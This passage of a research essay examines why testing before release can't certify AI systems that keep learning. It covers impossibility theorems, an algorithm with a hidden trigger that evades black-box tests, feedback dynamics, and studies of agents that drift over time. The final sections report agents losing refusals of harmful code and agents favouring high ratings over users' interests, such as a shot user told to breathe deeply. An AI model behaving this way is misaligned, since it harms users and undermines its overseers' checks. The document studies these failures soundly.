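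Luo and Barber call a test valid at level $\alpha$ if it certifies an algorithm with a risk of $\tau$ or more with a probability of at most $\alpha$, whatever the algorithm and the distribution. The power of the test is its probability of certifying an algorithm that deserves it. Their main theorem assumes that the loss lies between 0 and some constant $B$, and that there are infinitely many possible inputs or outcomes. Write $r$ for the algorithm's risk $R_{P,n}(\mathcal{A})$ and $r_{\max}$ for the largest risk that any function could have on $P$, and let

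$$\tilde{\tau} = \tau\left(1 + \frac{\alpha^{-1} - 1}{N}\right).$$

If $\tilde{\tau} < r_{\max}$, then for every algorithm and distribution with $r < \tau$, the power of any valid black-box test is at most

$$\min\left\{1,\; \alpha\left(1 + \frac{\tilde{\tau} - r}{r_{\max} - \tilde{\tau}}\right)^{N/n}\right\}.$$

The exponent $N/n$ is the number of full training sets that the data could fill.

The table gives this limit for a perfect algorithm, with $r = 0$, $r_{\max} = 1$, $\alpha = 5\%$ and $N$ so large that $\tilde{\tau}$ is practically equal to $\tau$.

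| Available data / training size ($N/n$) | Highest power, $\tau = 50\%$ | Highest power, $\tau = 10\%$ | Highest power, $\tau = 0.1\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 8.5% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 100% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 100% | 41.1% | 5.1% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 13.6% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A tester could achieve a power of 5% by ignoring the data and issuing certificates at random one time in twenty. To be certain of certifying a perfect algorithm at the 0.1% threshold, the tester needs about 3,000 times as much data as one training run uses. This figure comes from the rule of three, applied to whole training sets instead of single trials.

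The proof constructs a second algorithm that the tester can't tell from a perfect one. Let $n$ and $N$ both be 1,000 and $\tau$ be 10%. Because the test is finite and the data space is infinite, some possible case will almost certainly never come up in the test. If this case is in its training data, the second algorithm returns a model that is always wrong. Otherwise it copies the perfect algorithm. Suppose the distribution is altered slightly so that the case has a probability of 0.000105. The case then turns up in 10% of training sets, so the second algorithm has a risk of about 10%, and a valid test may certify it at most 5% of the time. But 90% of the tester's own samples will lack the case, and on those the two algorithms look the same. If $p$ is the probability of certifying the perfect algorithm, then $0.9p \le 0.05$, so $p$ is at most 5.6%, as in the table.

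Using the data more cleverly can hardly increase a test's power. For losses of 0 or 1, Luo and Barber describe a test that splits the data into batches of $n+1$ cases, trains a model on $n$ cases from each batch, tests it on the remaining one, and counts the failures. This test ignores most of the information in each model, yet its power is close to the limit when $n$ and $N$ are large and $r_{\max}$ is close to 1. If the loss has no upper bound, no valid black-box test has power above $\alpha$, however much data there is.

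### Stability does not rescue the test

One could reply that real learning algorithms do not collapse because of one training case. Statisticians call an algorithm stable if removing one training case changes its models only slightly, and many guarantees for cross-validation rely on stability. Luo and Barber measure stability by $\beta_1$, the average change in loss on a new case when one training case is removed, using the position in the training set where this average is largest. They then require the test to be valid only for algorithms with $\beta_1$ below some limit.

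If that limit is $2B/n$ or more, the bound on power stays the same. For 1,000 training cases and a loss between 0 and 1, a guarantee that $\beta_1 \le 0.002$ therefore does not help the tester. This is because the algorithm with the hidden trigger also counts as stable on average. Any given training case is the trigger only about once in 9,500 times, so removing a case rarely makes a difference.

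Much stronger stability does help. For an algorithm without internal randomness, Luo and Barber show that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left|R_P(\hat{f}_n) - R_{P,n}(\mathcal{A})\right|\right] \le 2n\beta_1.$$

With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta_1 = 0.00001$, a model's risk differs from the algorithm's by at most 0.02 on average. Testing one model is then enough, but only because every training set is assumed to produce a model of almost the same quality.

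Testers also can't establish stability by experiment without similar amounts of data. Kim and Barber (2022), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, call an algorithm $(\epsilon, \delta)$-stable if removing one training case changes the prediction for a new input by more than $\epsilon$ with a probability of at most $\delta$. Let $\delta^*_\epsilon$ be the true probability of such a change. For real-valued data, the power of any valid black-box test of stability is at most

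$$\alpha\left(\frac{1 - \delta^*_\epsilon}{1 - \delta}\right)^{\kappa},$$

capped at 1, where $\kappa$ is roughly the number of separate training sets that the data can fill. With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 10% and only enough data for one training set, a test certifies a perfectly stable algorithm at most 11% of the time. The limit disappears only when there is data for about 22 training sets. Knowing that the algorithm returns simple models, such as linear ones, does little to help, because the algorithm that produces them can still be arbitrarily complicated.

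Both results rely on infinite data spaces, but the set of texts of limited length is finite, so testers could in principle try every possible data set. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, added a computing budget to the stability problem and found a limit of the same form for any data space, with $\kappa$ replaced by the number of full-size training runs the budget allows. If the budget allows two such runs, the test in the example above has a power of at most 12%, even with unlimited data.

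None of this applies to someone who can analyse the algorithm. Mathematicians have proved stability for nearest-neighbour methods and ridge regression (a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients) by studying how they work. Averaging many models trained on random subsamples also makes an algorithm more stable by design.

### From trained models to deployed learners

These theorems are about algorithms trained on independent cases, and none of the papers studies a system that learns from its users. Applying the theorems to such a system is an inference, in which the snapshot corresponds to the fitted model and the update rule to the algorithm. A test before release then measures something like $R_P(\hat{f}_n)$, while the question about later behaviour is closer to one about $R_{P,n}(\mathcal{A})$.

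The theorem on risk fits a continuously learning system well in one respect, because it allows any procedure that turns a sequence of cases into a model, including one that updates after every case and depends on their order. Kim and Barber's theorem fits less well because it requires the order not to matter. Real users are less regular than independent draws from one distribution, but this does not weaken the limit, because a test that must be valid for irregular users must also be valid for independent draws, where the theorem already limits its power.

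The limit is less severe when the developer has more histories. A product that learns centrally, like Cursor's code-suggestion model, has a single history, so its record of use corresponds to $N/n = 1$. A developer with 3,000 personalised copies that learn separately can test each copy once after a month of use. If none fails, the results are enough to show that the average risk of month-old copies is below 0.1%, provided the histories are independent. They are not independent if all the users react to the same news. The results also don't show how risky the copies are at two months.

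The more serious objection is that a valid test has to guard against every conceivable algorithm, including one with a hidden trigger that nobody would build. Developers know their update rule, so they can exclude some of these algorithms. But with a large neural network, they cannot tell from the training code what it will learn from particular data. The theorem describes the position of a buyer or regulator who cannot see the update rule.

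### How fast a tested figure loses its value

Testers can carry a result forward if they know that each update changes little. Record each case as the input, the system's output and the correct answer, and let $Q_k$ be the distribution of such records after $k$ updates. The loss $L$ is a fixed function of the record, with values between 0 and 1. Suppose that no update, together with any change in the inputs or correct answers since the last one, moves this distribution by more than $e$ in total variation. No event then changes its probability by more than $e$, and this includes the event that the loss exceeds any given number $t$. Writing $R_k$ for the risk after $k$ updates,

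$$R_k - R_{k-1} = \int_0^1 \left[Q_k(L > t) - Q_{k-1}(L > t)\right] dt \le e.$$

Adding up the $k$ steps gives

$$R_k \le R_0 + k e.$$

Suppose a system has a tested risk of at most 0.001 and each update affects at most a fraction $e = 0.0005$ of cases. After 200 updates, the bound on its risk is $0.001 + 200 \times 0.0005 = 0.101$, so a system that failed on at most one case in a thousand when tested may now fail on up to about one in ten. At one update every five hours, 200 updates take about six weeks.

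The true risk could be far lower, since some updates repair failures and others cancel each other out. The risk reaches the bound only if every update turns another 0.05% of cases from successes into failures. If $e$ were a hundred times smaller, the bound after 200 updates would be 0.002, which many buyers would accept.

Testers seldom know $e$, and past updates are a poor guide to it. For the filter described earlier, an estimate based on the first five successful appeals would have been zero, but the sixth changed an answer. Testers can measure part of $e$ after an update by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and counting disagreements. This takes less work than a full test because it needs no answer key. But 3,000 comparisons without a disagreement show only that the versions differ on fewer than 0.1% of inputs. If that were all we knew about each of 200 updates, the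 bound would be 0.201, even if the inputs and correct answers had stayed the same.

The world can change as well as the system. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a related bound on the error of a predictor trained under one distribution and used under another. The bound adds one term for the distance between the two input distributions and another for the average change in the correct answers. Unlabelled data collected during use can help estimate the first term, but estimating the second requires labelled data.

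Without some such limit on the change, there is no general guarantee. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, considered learners that have labelled cases from the old distribution and only unlabelled ones from the new. They examined three assumptions:

- the inputs look similar in both distributions;
- some available rule does well on both;
- the correct answer to a given input has not changed.

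If either of the first two assumptions fails, no learning method is guaranteed to succeed, even if the other assumptions hold. People most often rely on the third, which is weak. A common remedy is to give more weight to old cases that resemble the new inputs. Ben David and colleagues constructed pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, but this reweighting greatly improves results on one and greatly worsens them on the other.

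These theorems about learning also imply that no testing method can, in general, use the old labels to work out the error rate of every candidate rule under the new distribution. If one could, a learner could use it to pick the best candidate, which the theorems rule out. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that even under very strong assumptions, the total amount of data required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Most of that data can be unlabelled, and a deployed system collects unlabelled data anyway.

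### The cost of testing again

The direct solution is to test each new state. To show that each of 1,000 personalised copies has a failure rate below 0.1%, a company needs about 3,000 trials per copy. If the copies update daily, that is three million trials a day. If a person took ten seconds to judge each output, the judging alone would take about 1,040 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Software can do the judging if it notices every failure.

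Good copies would also often fail this test. A copy with a true failure rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the maximum allowed, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials. If all 1,000 copies were this good, about 260 would still fail the test on any given day.

The company could instead run 3,000 trials in total, choosing a copy at random for each. If none fails, this shows that the average failure rate over all copies is below 0.1%. This plan takes a thousandth as many trials, but one copy in 1,100 could still fail every time, which matters to the person who uses it. Methods that keep a bound valid as data arrive, or that safely reuse one test set for many updates, reduce the number of trials needed but rely on assumptions of their own.

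Engineers faced a harder version of this problem long before AI systems learned in use. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers aircraft control software with a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Such software would fail about once every ten billion hours, so seeing a single failure would take, on average, over 1.1 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

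This calculation assumes that the probability of failure per input is constant, but in a continual learner it varies with time. Butler and Finelli noted that such variation would make testing even harder, because testers would have to put the system into a random state for each moment of interest and test it there.

They also examined programs that engineers had repaired after each failure, which resemble learning systems in that every version differs from the one before. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six recorded stages of repair. Statisticians can fit a curve to these figures and predict the reliability of the next version without testing it. On the fitted curve, this program would have reached the required reliability after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would have taken about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the data, the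 equivalent times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The prediction also assumes that each change is a repair, but learning from users can introduce faults as well as remove them.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites Littlewood and Strigini's paper of the same year for a similar limit on what can be established about ultra-reliable software. It adds that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically as "relatively modest". Many uses of AI need only modest reliability. Running 3,000 trials is feasible for a frozen system, but it is hard to repeat them for every state of a system that keeps learning.

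### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Engineers can use Bayesian statistics to combine test results with what they know about how they built a system and how earlier versions performed. Without this prior knowledge, even a long test with no failures is weak evidence that an equally long run afterwards will have none. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before testing, then after $N$ trials without a failure, the probability that the next $N$ will also have none is $(N+1)/(2N+1)$, or about one half. This calculation assumes that the system never changes.

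Suppose instead that the earlier evidence counts as much as 2,000 clean trials. In Bayesian terms, the engineers then start with an 86% probability that the failure rate is below 0.1%, and 995 new clean trials raise this to 95%. The company with 1,000 copies would then need about one million trials a day instead of three million. But the earlier evidence came from earlier states of the system, and counting it in full assumes that the updates since then have changed nothing important.

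Suppose engineers assume that an update has a 1% chance of introducing a fault, and that a version without the fault never fails. If the fault would affect 1% of cases, 300 trials without a failure reduce the probability that it is present from 1% to 0.05%. If it would affect 0.1% of cases, the same trials reduce that probability only to 0.74%. The low probability of the common fault comes mostly from the trials, but that of the rare fault comes almost entirely from the assumed 1%. The engineers can get that figure only from the design of the update rule or from a record of what earlier updates did.

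## Models of feedback between the system and its surroundings

The calculations in the last section mostly treated users as a source of independent cases. Real users react to what a system does, and a learning system then trains on their reactions. When an app predicts a jam on one road, some drivers take another, and the app later trains on traffic that its prediction helped create. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that outputs can also shape later inputs without anyone reacting, because an agent's choice of which tool to call partly determines its next input.

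A tester can't collect these later inputs before release, since they depend on outputs that the system hasn't produced yet. In simple mathematical models of such loops, some loops are unpredictable, for quite different reasons, and others settle down.

### Copies that drift apart

Pólya's urn starts with one red and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. A chatbot's memory could work in the same way. Suppose it starts with one short and one long sample reply, writes each new reply in the style of a randomly chosen sample, and adds that reply to the samples if the customer says thank you. If customers are equally likely to thank it for either style, the samples follow the urn's rule.

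Any particular sequence of $n$ draws with $k$ reds has the probability

$$\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!},$$

and there are $n!/(k!\,(n-k)!)$ such sequences. Multiplying the two gives $1/(n+1)$ for every $k$, so after 100 draws it is as likely that none was red as that 50 were. The share of red in each urn settles down in the long run, but the value it settles at is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Of 1,000 identical copies of the chatbot, about 100 will end up writing long replies less than 10% of the time, and about 100 will write them more than 90% of the time.

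This is path dependence. A test at release would correctly show that every copy writes long replies half the time, and more testing would only make that figure more precise. Watching a copy in use is much more informative. If half of the first $n$ draws were red, the standard deviation of the final share of red is $1/(2\sqrt{n+3})$.

| Draws so far, half of them red | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
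| Standard deviation of the final share | 0.289 | 0.139 | 0.049 | 0.016 |

Forecasts improve because early draws matter most. Adding a red ball before the first draw raises the expected final share of red from 50% to 67%, but adding one after 100 draws, 50 of them red, raises it only to 50.5%. A developer who wants to correct a copy's course should therefore do it early, even though that is when there is the least evidence about where the copy is heading.

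The urn's draws are also exchangeable, since the probability of a sequence depends on how many reds it contains, not their order. The record of one urn is statistically identical to repeated tosses of a coin whose bias was picked at random beforehand. So a system can learn from every case and still have a history that can be analysed with ordinary statistics, but that history gives no information about how the next copy will behave.

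### Errors that grow

The second kind of unpredictability needs no randomness at all. The logistic map takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and repeatedly applies the rule

$$x_{t+1} = r\,x_t\,(1 - x_t).$$

At $r = 4$, the gap between two sequences that start $10^{-10}$ apart roughly doubles at each step. Since $2^{30}$ is about a billion, the gap is about 0.1 after 30 steps, and soon afterwards the sequences have no visible relation to each other. A forecaster who knows the rule perfectly and the starting value to ten decimal places can therefore predict about 30 steps. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten more steps.

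The Lyapunov exponent measures this growth. For a rule $x_{t+1} = f(x_t)$ it is the long-run average

$$\lambda = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \ln |f'(x_t)|,$$

and a small initial gap $d_0$ grows roughly like $d_0 e^{\lambda t}$. At $r = 4$ the exponent is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, for almost every starting value. At $r = 2.5$ the same map settles at $x = 0.6$, where $f' = -0.5$. The exponent is then about $-0.69$ and small gaps halve at each step. A system with several variables has several exponents. Chaos usually means that the largest is positive while the system stays within bounds.

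The two models are hard to predict in different ways. Suppose a value of $x$ above 0.9 counts as a failure. At $r = 4$, almost every copy of the map fails on about 20% of steps in the long run, so one long test of one copy gives the failure rate of almost all of them, though nobody can predict whether step 1,000 will be a failure. With the urn, a long test of one copy gives only that copy's rate. The urn is therefore the bigger problem for a buyer who cares about average failure rates, while chaos matters more to one who needs to know what the system will do on a particular day.

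### Several places to settle

Urns can settle at any share, but many systems have only a few end states. An attractor is a region of states that trajectories approach and then stay in, and its basin is the set of starting points that lead there. Suppose users' reactions favour long or short replies, whichever are already more common, so that a share $s$ of long replies becomes $s^2 / (s^2 + (1-s)^2)$ after each update. Within seven updates, a share of 51% rises above 99% and one of 49% falls below 1%. The attractors are 0% and 100%, and the boundary between their basins is at 50%.

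The lasting change can also be in the users. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models people who adjust how much work they hand to an AI as their own skill changes. Small differences at the start can decide whether someone keeps their skill or loses it, and in the model a more capable AI widens the range of starting conditions that lead to low skill.

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue, entirely by analogy, that sensitivity to small differences and multiple attractors are both plausible in AI systems that learn. Context processing and memory management are strongly non-linear and high-dimensional, and small differences can grow in such settings. Training on new data can end in any of many local minima of the loss, and stored notes influence what the system retrieves and stores next. Randomness in the outputs doesn't remove sensitivity, since random systems can also have positive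 Lyapunov exponents. This randomness may move a system out of a shallow attractor, but users can deepen that attractor by rewarding the answers typical of it.

They argue that the burden of proof is as uneven for attractors as it is for sensitivity. One trajectory that settles somewhere new proves that another attractor exists, but showing that testers have found every attractor requires a claim about the whole state space. If 100 randomly drawn trajectories all settle in the same harmless attractor, there may still be another whose basin covers up to 3% of histories, by the rule of three. An attacker can deliberately aim for histories in that basin.

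A single diverging pair proves that nearby starts can end far apart, which is enough to prevent a reliable forecast near those starts, but it does not prove chaos. Shares of 49% and 51% move apart quickly in the example above, yet that system is not chaotic, because small gaps shrink again once a trajectory is well inside either basin. To show chaos, one would have to see small gaps keep growing along the trajectory.

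### Chaos between simple learners

A system's surroundings may contain other learners, and then very simple ones are enough for chaos. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied two players who learn rock-paper-scissors by reinforcement. If $x_i$ is how often the first player makes move $i$, $y$ holds the second player's frequencies and $A$ holds the first player's payoffs, then

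$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\left[(Ay)_i - x^{\top}Ay\right].$$

A move becomes more common at a rate proportional to its current frequency and to how far its score exceeds the average. The second player learns by the same rule. A win scores 1 and a loss scores $-1$, while a tie scores $\epsilon$ for one player and $-\epsilon$ for the other.

The motion is regular when $\epsilon = 0$, but when $\epsilon = 0.25$ it can be regular or chaotic, depending on where the players start. In one set of runs, the first player began by choosing rock half the time and split the rest between paper and scissors. Starting with 3% paper gave chaos, while 4% gave regular motion. In the chaotic run, the largest Lyapunov exponent was about 0.017, so a small gap between trajectories doubled about every 42 units of the model's time. Sato and colleagues found regular and chaotic trajectories so finely interwoven that one can't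 tell in advance which kind an arbitrary starting point will produce. The average payoff was the same as if both players had chosen at random with equal probabilities, so here too the long-run average was easier to predict than the path.

In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) worked out when learning settles down in randomly generated games with very many moves. They found that the range of learning parameters that let it settle shrinks to zero as the number of players grows.

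Speed of learning matters as well. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, analysed a large population choosing repeatedly between two options that get worse as more people use them, such as two roads. Let $b$ be the share on the first road at which both are equally slow, and let $a$ be the learning rate. If everyone learns at the same rate and starts with the same habits, the share $x$ on the first road changes by

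$$x_{t+1} = \frac{x_t}{x_t + (1 - x_t)\,e^{a(x_t - b)}}.$$

Near the balance point, each round multiplies a small deviation by $1 - a\,b(1-b)$. The deviation dies out if $a\,b(1-b) < 2$, which for $b = 0.6$ means a learning rate below about 8.3. At higher rates, each overshoot is larger than the last. Bielawski and colleagues prove that fast enough learning becomes chaotic when the roads differ, including in mixed populations. This chaos does not come from conflict, since the drivers all want the same thing. The share on each road, averaged over time, still converges to the balance point, but journeys take longer on average than they would if traffic stayed there.

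### When retraining settles down

The best-known result on the other side comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is "performative" if it changes the outcome it is about. A bank that charges a customer more because it predicts a default, for example, makes the default more likely. Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of cases that arises when a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. The developer repeatedly collects data and fits the best model for them:

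$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z; \theta).$$

Three numbers determine whether the theorem applies.

- The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the world responds. Changing the parameters by a distance $d$ moves the distribution of cases by at most $\varepsilon d$, measured by how far one has to shift probability to turn the old distribution into the new one.
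- The curvature $\gamma$ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the parameters change.
- The smoothness $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.

Each retraining multiplies the distance to a stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

this factor is below 1, and retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Further retraining then returns the same model.

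Take an app that predicts how many minutes a drive will take. If it predicts 20 minutes, the drive takes 20 on average. Each extra minute in the prediction scares off enough drivers to make the road $c$ minutes faster. With the squared-error loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(y - \theta)^2$, retraining sets the new prediction to the average drive under the old one:

$$\theta_{t+1} = 20 - c\,(\theta_t - 20).$$

This loss has $\gamma = \beta = 1$, and the sensitivity is $c$, so the theorem guarantees convergence if $c < 1$. The table shows the predictions starting from 24 minutes.

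| Retrainings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 0.5$ | 24.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 19.5 | 20.3 | 19.9 |
| $c = 1.2$ | 24.0 | 15.2 | 25.8 | 13.1 | 28.3 | 10.0 |

Close to the threshold, convergence can be too slow to notice. Getting within 0.1 minutes of the stable prediction takes six retrainings at $c = 0.5$ but 368 at $c = 0.99$.

A more strongly curved loss can restore convergence. Suppose $c = 1.2$ and the developer adds a penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 15)^2$ that pulls predictions towards an old default of 15 minutes. Retraining then takes the average of 15 and the observed time, which halves the factor from 1.2 to 0.6. The predictions settle at 18.4 minutes, but the drive then takes 21.9, so the developer gives up accuracy for stability. Perdomo and colleagues' condition doesn't cover this case, because the penalty raises their $\beta$ along with $\gamma$. *Partially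 Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a version that does cover it, because it counts only how the slope of the loss changes with the data. That paper also shows that convergence is easier if only part of the change in the data comes from the model. Changes from outside then move the stable point, so retraining has to follow it.

The theorem makes strong assumptions about the world and the loss. Deploying the same model twice must produce the same reaction, which fails if users remember the first deployment. The loss must be strongly convex and therefore have a single minimum, while the loss of a large neural network has many local minima. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that for any $\varepsilon$ at or above $\gamma/\beta$, there are problems in which retraining never converges. Real systems at or above this threshold may still converge, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

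The world's response can also jump. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice, because decision-makers often act when a prediction crosses a threshold. The filter that blocks requests at a score of 0.5 is one such system.

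Retraining can converge to a bad result. Suppose a forecast is partly self-fulfilling, so that an event forecast with probability $p$ happens with probability $0.5 + 0.8(p - 0.5)$. A forecast of 100% comes true 90% of the time, for a mean squared error of 0.10. Retraining lowers the forecast to 90%, then to 82%, and eventually to 50%, where the error is 0.25, the largest of any forecast. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that retraining can converge to the point of largest error whenever $\varepsilon$ lies between $\gamma/(2\beta)$ and $\gamma/\beta$. A proof of convergence makes later behaviour predictable, but a tester still has to check whether the stable behaviour is acceptable.

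### Measurements on language models

We need empirical evidence to tell whether a real system behaves like the urn, the chaotic map or the road with $c = 0.5$. Several experiments from 2026 tested for signs of sensitivity or attractors in language models whose output becomes part of their next input.

The strictest evidence comes from an artificial loop in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026), which fed models a probability-weighted average of the possible next words instead of one chosen word. Depending on the settings, the loop either repeated a text or became chaotic. In a detailed scan of one small model, 30% of the combinations of settings met the test for chaos. For one combination, Jones proved that two different repeating loops are both attractors. Changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which alters the rounding, changed the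 text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 repeating ones. Unlike ordinary text generation, where the context grows, the loop keeps the prompt fixed and always feeds back a single averaged input.

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, studied a committee of five language-model agents that discusses a policy question for 20 rounds. Exact reruns on the researchers' own hardware were identical. For each of 12 scenarios, they then reworded or reformatted the question in 19 ways without changing its meaning. The discussions drifted apart over the rounds and often ended in a different recommendation. When the agents each answered once without discussion, the recommendations often changed less.

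On commercial services, repeated runs of the same question diverged even with the randomness setting at zero. In one scenario, the fitted growth rate of the distance between runs was 0.022 per round for agents of one kind without assigned roles and 0.095 for a mix of models. From round 3 to round 20, these rates would multiply the distance by about 1.5 and 5. Letting agents see only the last 3 arguments instead of 15 lowered the rate in all four scenarios tested. Shimao and colleagues do not claim to have proved chaos, and fivefold growth is far too little to establish it.

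A follow-up, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026), suggests that most small disturbances have no effect. The study nudged a model's internal activity at chosen words. Where the model's two best candidates for the next word were nearly tied, the text changed within ten tokens (words or parts of words) in 604 of 5,120 trials. Where one candidate was clearly ahead, the text changed in none of 2,560. The study followed 15 of the changed texts to the end of the discussion, and three led to a different final decision. Those 15 were a selected set, so the result does not show how often this happens in general.

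*Chaos in reason* (2026) describes runs in which a small disturbance stays hidden, and may even shrink, while both copies of the system produce the same words. Once one word differs, the copies diverge abruptly. The Lyapunov exponent is negative before this divergence and positive after it, which makes an overall exponent hard to define for ordinary text generation. The paper reports no robust overall value.

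There is also evidence of attractors. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) examined models that repeatedly revise their own answers. Once a model entered an attractor, its next answer stayed there with a probability above 0.9 in almost every case, and progress towards correct answers nearly stopped. Runs can still leave such an attractor, since a probability of exactly 0.9 per step would keep only 35% of them inside for ten steps. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, ran a small model in 30-step loops that kept adding to a transcript. Two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different groups of texts about 35% of the time. The paper is a single-author preprint, and the figure depends on how one groups the texts.

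In all these experiments the weights stayed fixed and no users took part, so the results are evidence about in-context learning. Measuring $\varepsilon$ would be more useful for a product that retrains on its users' reactions. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test for whether predictions will change outcomes, which a developer can run while labelling data, before training a model. To check the convergence condition, the developer also needs to know the size of the change, and could estimate it by deploying slightly different versions and comparing the data that come back. Cursor's frequent releases provide many versions to compare, but the company would have to separate users' reactions to each version from ordinary changes in what those users are working on.

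## Experiments that let a system learn and test it again

The most direct way to find out whether learning changes a system's behaviour is to test it, let it learn and test it again. If the questions and the model's weights stay the same, any consistent difference must come from what the system stored between the tests. Several groups ran such experiments on AI agents in 2025 and 2026.

### A coding agent that refused less

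In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large language model for programming. The agent spent three rounds on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software problems, and summarised strategies from its own attempts. Without changing the model's weights, the researchers then put these strategies into the agent's context and repeated RedCode-Gen, a test made up of requests for harmful code.

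| Response to harmful requests | Before learning | After learning | After learning, with a caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Harmful completion | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

Refusals fell by 45.0 percentage points, which is also a relative fall of about 45% because the starting figure was close to 100%. In the remaining quarter of cases after learning, the agent neither refused nor completed the harmful task. The caution in the last column, an instruction to treat memories as references and decide independently, restored about a quarter of the lost refusals.

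The first test described the snapshot accurately, but it poorly predicted how the same agent would behave after three rounds of ordinary programming. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because it used one model and one set of learning tasks, and the agent could store different strategies in another run.

### High ratings at the customer's expense

Shao and colleagues also studied agents that remember how users rated their past actions. They wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and ratings followed by a new request. In one service case, the agent offered a refund the customer hadn't asked for. In a medical case, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths.

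Across seven models, agents put past ratings ahead of the interests of users or the business in an average of 71.8% of cases. Without the memories, none of the models ever did so. Telling the agents to treat memories as references lowered the average to 51.4%. Because the researchers wrote the histories, these figures show how models react to such a history, not how often an agent would acquire one.

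In another experiment, an agent built up its own history over 100 rounds of simulated customer service, answering ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable for the first five tests and collapsed at the sixth. Shortly before the sixth test, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then associated refunds with high ratings. As with the filter that passed a request after six appeals, the earlier results did not indicate that the behaviour would change.

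### Changes to weights, tools and workflows

Safety declined more gradually when models learned by updating their weights. Shao and colleagues examined models trained by Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding tasks and learns from solving them. All of these models gave fewer safe answers after training. The researchers tested two of them every 10 steps for 200 steps, and safety fell steadily in both. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before Absolute-Zero training. A computer-use agent that trained on its own failures lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

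An agent's workflow can also change while the model stays fixed. AFlow revised a coding agent's workflow over 20 rounds to improve it, using performance as the only criterion. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and harmful completions rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The new workflow makes three separate attempts and selects one, sometimes a more detailed answer that is also more harmful. If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of refusing, and the workflow refused only when all three attempts did, it would refuse $0.363^3$, or 4.8%, of requests. Attempts at the same request are probably not independent, so the close match with 5.6% may be partly luck. But the calculation shows how a workflow can lose most of its refusals without any single attempt becoming less likely to refuse.

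The results on tools are harder to interpret because they include no test before learning. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks, in which a tool written for the first task might be unsafe in the second. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. The researchers also made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects. When agents had to turn these samples into tools, even the best model refused only 7.28%. Both results are reasons to be careful about letting agents build or collect tools, but neither shows that the agents became less safe.

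Training on a narrow task can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to it. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning language models on insecure code made them misaligned in other areas too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a milder example, in which rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model talk about goblins more often. Both are only analogues of continual learning, because developers chose the training data and trained the models deliberately. They show that changing a model's weights can have harmful side effects, but not how likely those effects are when the data come from ordinary use.

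### Learning only from harmless tasks

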